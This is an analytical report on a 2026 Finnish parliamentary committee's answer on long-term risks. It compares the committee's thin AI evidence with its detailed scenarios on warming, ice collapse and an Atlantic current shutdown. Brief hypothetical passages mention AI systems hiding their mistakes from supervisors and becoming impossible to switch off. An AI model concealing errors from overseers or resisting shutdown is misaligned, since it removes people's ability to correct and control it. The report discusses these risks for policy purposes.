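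According to the organisation, the key uncertainty is whether the transition is controlled or leaves some actors permanently behind, rather than whether AI will develop. Falling behind could well be permanent, because small differences in the rate of improvement compound. If two actors started level, and the leader's systems improved by 10 per cent a month and the follower's by 8 per cent (both figures are invented), the leader's systems would be three times as good after five years.

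A country could keep up with other countries and still lose control of its systems, and the race with attackers makes this more likely. Suppose an attacker's system finds a new way into a hospital network on a Friday night, and the hospital's staff cannot approve a repair until Monday. The hospital will soon let its own system make repairs without approval. If every hospital, bank and power company does the same, after some years nobody will be able to withdraw that permission without leaving the network open to attack. The committee's summary does not include this step, but it follows from the race with attackers.

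The organisation also proposed that Finland and the EU use their strength in 6G and other telecommunications to spread AI infrastructure out, closer to sensors and devices, so that it depends less on a few large platforms. Designers would have to build in security, control and oversight from the start. Spreading the infrastructure out would help against a failing or hostile supplier, but it might not help against a system that its owners no longer control, since software running on a million devices is harder to switch off than software in one data centre.

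The committee had only this one AI scenario to work with, although others are plausible. *Kyberturvallisuuden skenaariot 2035* (2026), from Traficom, the agency that runs the Cyber Security Centre, describes four scenarios developed with the help of more than 200 experts. In one of them, large language models disappoint their investors and agents handle only everyday tasks under tight limits. Progress during 2026 has made that future look less likely, but comparing it with the others can still show committee members which assumptions matter. In a summary of the project, Traficom (2026) wrote that the most critical risks may arise where technological dependence, weak governance and the merging of digital and physical systems build up together, which is close to what the committee heard. Traficom finished its scenarios on 20 April, two days before the committee adopted its answer.

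### Weapons, extinction and loss of control

Loss of control appears in the evidence only in passing, in references to code that agents change without direct human supervision and to a transition that may or may not be controlled. Neither weapons made with the help of AI nor human extinction appears. A witness may have raised these subjects, but if so, the committee did not think them worth including in its summary.

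Another committee, the Audit Committee, came closest to discussing general AI. Its experts had told it that if AI could do every cognitive task that people can, its effects would be wider than those of electricity or semiconductors. The committee drew conclusions about productivity, research and education. Such an AI could also plan a cyberattack, design a virus or do the work of the people who are supposed to supervise it, but the April answer contains nothing on this.

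In its own part of the answer, the committee was more worried than its witnesses' topics would suggest. It wrote that AI's abilities were changing from month to month, that new problems would soon replace many of today's, and that rapid technological change posed risks to social peace. It added that a fierce geopolitical race makes it hard to reach international agreements that limit the risks. This is one of the document's most important sentences about AI, because such a race can push every side to accept dangers that none would accept alone. But the committee did not say which risks the agreements should limit or what Finland could do to bring them about. It then recommended AI that helps against ecological crises and increases well-being around the world.

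None of the five contributors to the February hearing represented a company or laboratory that builds the most advanced AI, and none specialised in keeping such systems under human control or in biological weapons. A researcher who tests whether AI models deceive their developers could have told members what the tests find and how far to trust them. A biosecurity specialist could have explained which steps in creating a dangerous virus become easier with AI and which still take years of laboratory practice. For the 2022 book, the committee had drawn on nineteen researchers, many of whom worked on AI itself.

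### Three ecological crises

The committee gathered its environmental evidence differently. Experts had found the government's treatment of ecological tipping points too thin, so the committee asked how environmental crises could affect Finns' everyday lives over the next 25 to 50 years. It requested a description of such crises from Janne Hukkinen, a professor of environmental policy. He appeared on 18 February with five other witnesses, according to Eduskunnan tulevaisuusvaliokunta's *Pöytäkirja TuVP 4/2026 vp* (2026). Experts on food and health then commented on his scenarios from the perspective of their fields.

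| | Warming above 4°C | Collapse of ice in Greenland and West Antarctica | Halt of the Atlantic current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Finland | Warms faster than the world as a whole, most of all in winter; more storms, heatwaves and droughts | Sea level rises suddenly by 1–2 metres | Severe cold, or very large swings in weather |
| Food | Several serious national disruptions by 2050 | Much the same, with extra costs for storage and transport | Hardly any seed crops in central Finland |
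| Power and water | Power cuts of up to several weeks in rural areas, and long breaks in water supply | Lasting damage to coastal infrastructure, polluted drinking water | Energy disruptions and long power cuts in hard winters |
| Health | More infections from water and ticks, and heat that is hardest on old people | Mould, long evacuations, infections from floodwater | Weaker laboratories and vaccine supply, but perhaps fewer diseases from ticks |

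All three of Hukkinen's scenarios assume that environmental policy falls behind environmental change and that technology does not solve the problem. Crises then overlap, so people face a new one while still recovering from the last. The danger comes largely from the way systems depend on each other. A storm that cuts the power also stops electric vehicles, telephones and water pumps, and soon affects food deliveries and home care. Rescue workers may also have to counter false rumours, because official information does not get through.

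In the 4°C scenario, Finland's food supply is at risk even if its own harvest is reasonable. Five plant species produce 60 per cent of the calories the world needs, and bad weather could hit several of the main growing regions in the same year. Political tensions could also cut transport routes for weeks. Factories can make protein artificially, but carbohydrates, which supply most of the energy people need, are much harder to produce at a reasonable cost.

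In the ice-collapse scenario, the committee describes a sudden rise of 1 to 2 metres as moderate, but only compared with a full collapse, which the statement describes as very unlikely within 50 years. In 2021 the UN's climate panel put the likely rise by 2100, under very high emissions, at 0.63 to 1.01 metres. The Finnish coast is also still rising after the last ice age, by nearly a centimetre a year around Vaasa, but over 50 years that would offset less than half a metre. If the sea rose 1 to 2 metres, the smallest coastal towns would start to empty, larger ones would begin huge flood defence projects, and insurers would stop covering some areas. Inland cities might gain from people leaving the coast. The climate panel has estimated that a one-metre rise could force 13 million people in Bangladesh to move, and some of the people displaced around the world might come to Finland.

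The third scenario concerns AMOC, the ocean current that carries heat to the North Atlantic. If it stopped and Finland became much colder, farmers in the south could probably still grow some crops by returning to old varieties that ripen in a short summer. In central Finland, almost all production of crops grown for their seeds would end. Imports could not make up the difference, because the same change in climate would disrupt other growing areas, for example by making monsoon rains less reliable. Long power cuts would weaken the laboratories and vaccine deliveries the country needs to control epidemics.

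The scenarios call for different and sometimes opposite preparations. For example, *Kirjallinen asiantuntijalausunto* (Kaljonen, 2026), a statement from the Finnish Environment Institute, recommends growing more peas and beans. Finland produces only 54 per cent of the legumes it needs and imports about 80 per cent of its supplementary protein for animal feed. Legumes also take nitrogen from the air, so growing more of them would reduce the need for fertiliser made with Russian ammonia. The recommendation makes sense if Finland gets warmer. But if the Atlantic current stopped, hardly anyone could grow legumes even in the south, and the new processing plants would be short of crops.

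Some measures work in every scenario. Finland produces more than 21 million tonnes of biomass a year from farms, forests, food factories and waste, including 15.5 million tonnes of manure, and could recycle far more of the nutrients in it. Better storage and more varied crops would help whether the climate warms or cools. The committee wrote that different species would thrive in different crises and that farmers need alternative methods and structures.

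Kaljonen also questioned part of Hukkinen's advice, agreeing that new food technologies were an important way to prepare but warning that they could make the country depend on energy and on a few owners of capital. The objection is strong because Hukkinen also described power cuts, which would stop a factory that makes protein with electricity but leave stored grain usable. In the committee's summary of the AI evidence, no expert tests another's answer in this way.

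The two sets of evidence describe much the same mechanism, a fault that spreads through systems that depend on each other. The committee traced the effects of an environmental fault as far as a farm, a hospital and a kitchen, but it traced those of an AI fault only as far as "hundreds of processes". It could have asked the same food and health experts what would happen if the country's largest AI supplier failed for two weeks, or if it failed during a power cut.

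### Proof that comes too late

The committee based its clearest conclusion about irreversible harm on the environmental evidence. It wrote that the most treacherous problem is that people do not know when they are crossing a tipping point. Anyone who waits for scientific proof of the change will be too late, because the change will already have happened.

Proof of a lasting decline in the Atlantic current may come too late to act on. Scientists have measured the current continuously across the whole ocean only since 2004, and its strength varies naturally from year to year and decade to decade. They may need several more decades of data to distinguish a lasting decline from an ordinary weak period, and the current could cross the threshold before then. Witnesses described similar thresholds for sea ice, permafrost and the Greenland ice sheet in the Arctic, which has warmed 2.5 to 4 times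 as fast as the rest of the world in recent decades. They added that the region would also respond quickly to a change for the better, if it came in time.

The same reasoning applies to AI. If a company's systems hid their mistakes from the people who supervise them, the company might get reliable evidence of the problem only when it could no longer switch the systems off. The committee did not make this connection. In its 2021 advice on AI, it warned that whoever waits until a technology is completely safe will lose the lead. That is also a warning against waiting, but it recommends the opposite course.

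The argument has a limit in both fields. A government cannot act against every unproven danger, and to choose between them it needs some idea of how likely each one is.

### Missing probabilities and loose wild cards

According to the committee's experts, the government's report gives no probabilities and does not clearly separate probable or inevitable developments from unlikely ones that would have enormous effects. This makes it harder for decision-makers to set priorities, because the ageing of the population, which is practically certain, and the break-up of Russia, which may never happen, both appear as things to prepare for.

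Anna Kontula, the committee's chair, presented the answer to Parliament on 27 May. According to the minutes, she said that politics is a constant series of choices and that it is extremely important to consider how likely different futures are. She also wanted to know what each would mean for families, workers, people not yet born and other species.

The government could object that nobody can calculate such probabilities, and that its scenarios are not predictions. This is a good objection for whole scenarios. Each of the four combines one development from each of 14 areas, including the EU and migration. Even if every development had a 50 per cent chance given the others, the whole combination would have a chance of only 1 in 16,384, and a ministry would learn nothing from such a figure.

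For single events, however, rough estimates are possible and useful, even when experts disagree. In 2021 the UN's climate panel had medium confidence that the Atlantic current would not collapse before 2100. Two years later, the Danish researchers Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen estimated that it could collapse at any time between 2025 and 2095. Together, the estimates show that the danger is disputed but not negligible. Hukkinen's statement contained no numbers either, so the committee did not meet the standard it set for the government. Still, the words "very unlikely" for the fastest collapse of the ice are more useful than no estimate.

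The committee's other criticism was that the government had only loosely connected epidemics, volcanic eruptions, solar storms and perhaps even radical technology to its main analysis. The experts had praised the government for including wild cards at all, but complained that it did not examine how such sudden changes would affect the scenarios or the choice of policies.

The Environment Committee gave a good example in an opinion published by Eduskunta. It noted that the government mentions an ice age in Europe as a wild card, then discussed the weakening of the Atlantic current, which it thought could have catastrophic consequences. It also cited researchers in Stockholm who find that humanity has crossed seven of nine planetary boundaries, the limits within which the Earth's main natural systems stay stable, and that this makes abrupt, irreversible changes more likely. An event that is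 becoming more likely for known reasons belongs among the main developments rather than the wild cards.

There is also a simple mathematical reason to take wild cards seriously. A hypothetical event with a 1 per cent chance of happening each year has an 18 per cent chance of happening at least once in the twenty years that the government's report covers. With ten such independent events, the chance of at least one happening is about 87 per cent. A ministry can reasonably ignore any one of the ten, but if it ignores them all it will probably be caught unprepared. The committee did not make this calculation but came to a similar view, writing that crises are becoming normal and that wild cards are no longer so wild.

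The committee sensibly proposed that the government assess the size of the effects of events whose timing nobody can predict, as well as probabilities. The analysis would then include solar storms and volcanic eruptions on the basis of the damage they could do. The same method would have covered an engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody can switch off, but the committee listed neither.

### Resolutions 3 and 6

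Eduskunta's *Eduskunnan kirjelmä EK 25/2026 vp* (2026) contains the final wording of both resolutions. In resolution 3, Parliament requires the government to be better prepared to meet the challenges of change that AI creates and, more generally, to tolerate uncertainty and continual, overlapping crises. In resolution 6, it requires the government to consider how society must adapt to different ecological crises when securing the food supply and the continuity of other critical functions, and to keep working to solve these crises.

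Resolution 6 is easier to act on because it names what the government has to protect. The Ministry of Agriculture and Forestry can check whether its plans for seed, fertiliser and storage would work in a much colder Finland as well as a warmer one. Because the resolution uses the word "different", a plan that covers only warming does not meet the demand. The resolution also covers both adapting to the crises and solving them, which is important for irreversible changes.

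Resolution 3 doesn't specify anything that the government has to protect, and it groups AI with every other kind of uncertainty in a single sentence. A ministry could therefore report progress after sending its staff on a course about chatbots. The resolution also treats AI as something to prepare for but not to influence, even though Finland has a say in how the EU regulates AI, and its public authorities decide which systems to buy and how much freedom to give them.

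The committee could have used the February evidence to support a stronger demand. It could have required the government to ensure that critical functions can continue if a major AI supplier fails, or to limit what AI agents may do in public services without a person's approval. It could also have asked for an assessment of the worst dangers of advanced AI, which would have cost little and committed nobody to a policy.

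Neither resolution sets a deadline, provides money or makes one ministry responsible, and neither mentions probabilities or irreversible change. Resolution 6 is the better of the two, but a government could still satisfy it with a few paragraphs in its yearly report.

### Why AI got the weaker answer

The committee does not explain the difference, so any explanation is partly inference. Judging by attendance, however, the members were not simply more interested in the environment. Four members were present for all the evidence on 25 February, but only three for all the evidence on ecological catastrophe a week earlier.

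Part of the explanation is that researchers can measure ice and ocean currents, and an agronomist can say fairly exactly which crops will fail in a shorter summer, but nobody has comparable data on how people might lose control of advanced AI. Climate research is also better organised for advising politicians. The Environment Committee's hearing plan for the same government report lists three standing science panels, on climate, nature and the forest bioeconomy. Finland has no equally established panel on the risks of AI.

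But a lack of science cannot explain why the subject is missing altogether. In January 2025, about a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the first International AI Safety Report, which covers both biological weapons and loss of control and sets out where researchers disagree. The committee also had a direct link to the international discussion through its deputy chair, Timo Harakka, who represented it at the AI summit in Delhi from 17 to 21 February. He reported on the trip at the same meeting as the AI hearing.

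The choice of witnesses probably mattered more. Their evidence closely matches their fields. Witnesses on cyber and hybrid threats warned about attacks and manipulation, and the concern about long chains of suppliers fits the field of security of supply. It is fairly safe to infer that a biosecurity expert would have talked about viruses.

The committee's choice of witnesses followed from its questions. It asked what could go badly wrong with the environment over 25 to 50 years, but its questions on AI were about influence on people's thinking and about agents, both already in the news. The committee wrote that its answer concentrates on matters of great importance more than 25 years ahead, and Kontula told Parliament that it had examined its themes over that period. Yet the only date in the AI scenario is 2035, nine years away. Members may have thought, understandably, that nobody could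 see further in such a fast-moving field, but they could have asked for several scenarios instead of a forecast, as they did for the climate.

The environment and agriculture committees also pressed for action on ecological change or the food supply. The committees that commented on AI (education, audit and working life) wrote mostly about skills, productivity and jobs. Parties from the Greens to the Centre can also agree on food security, which may have made it easier to settle on a specific text, though there is no record of the negotiations over the wording.

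The committee's remit is the weakest explanation. Military uses of AI belong partly to the committees for defence and foreign affairs, which might explain why weapons are absent. But assessing technology and its effects on society is one of the committee's own main tasks, while the environment has a separate parliamentary committee.
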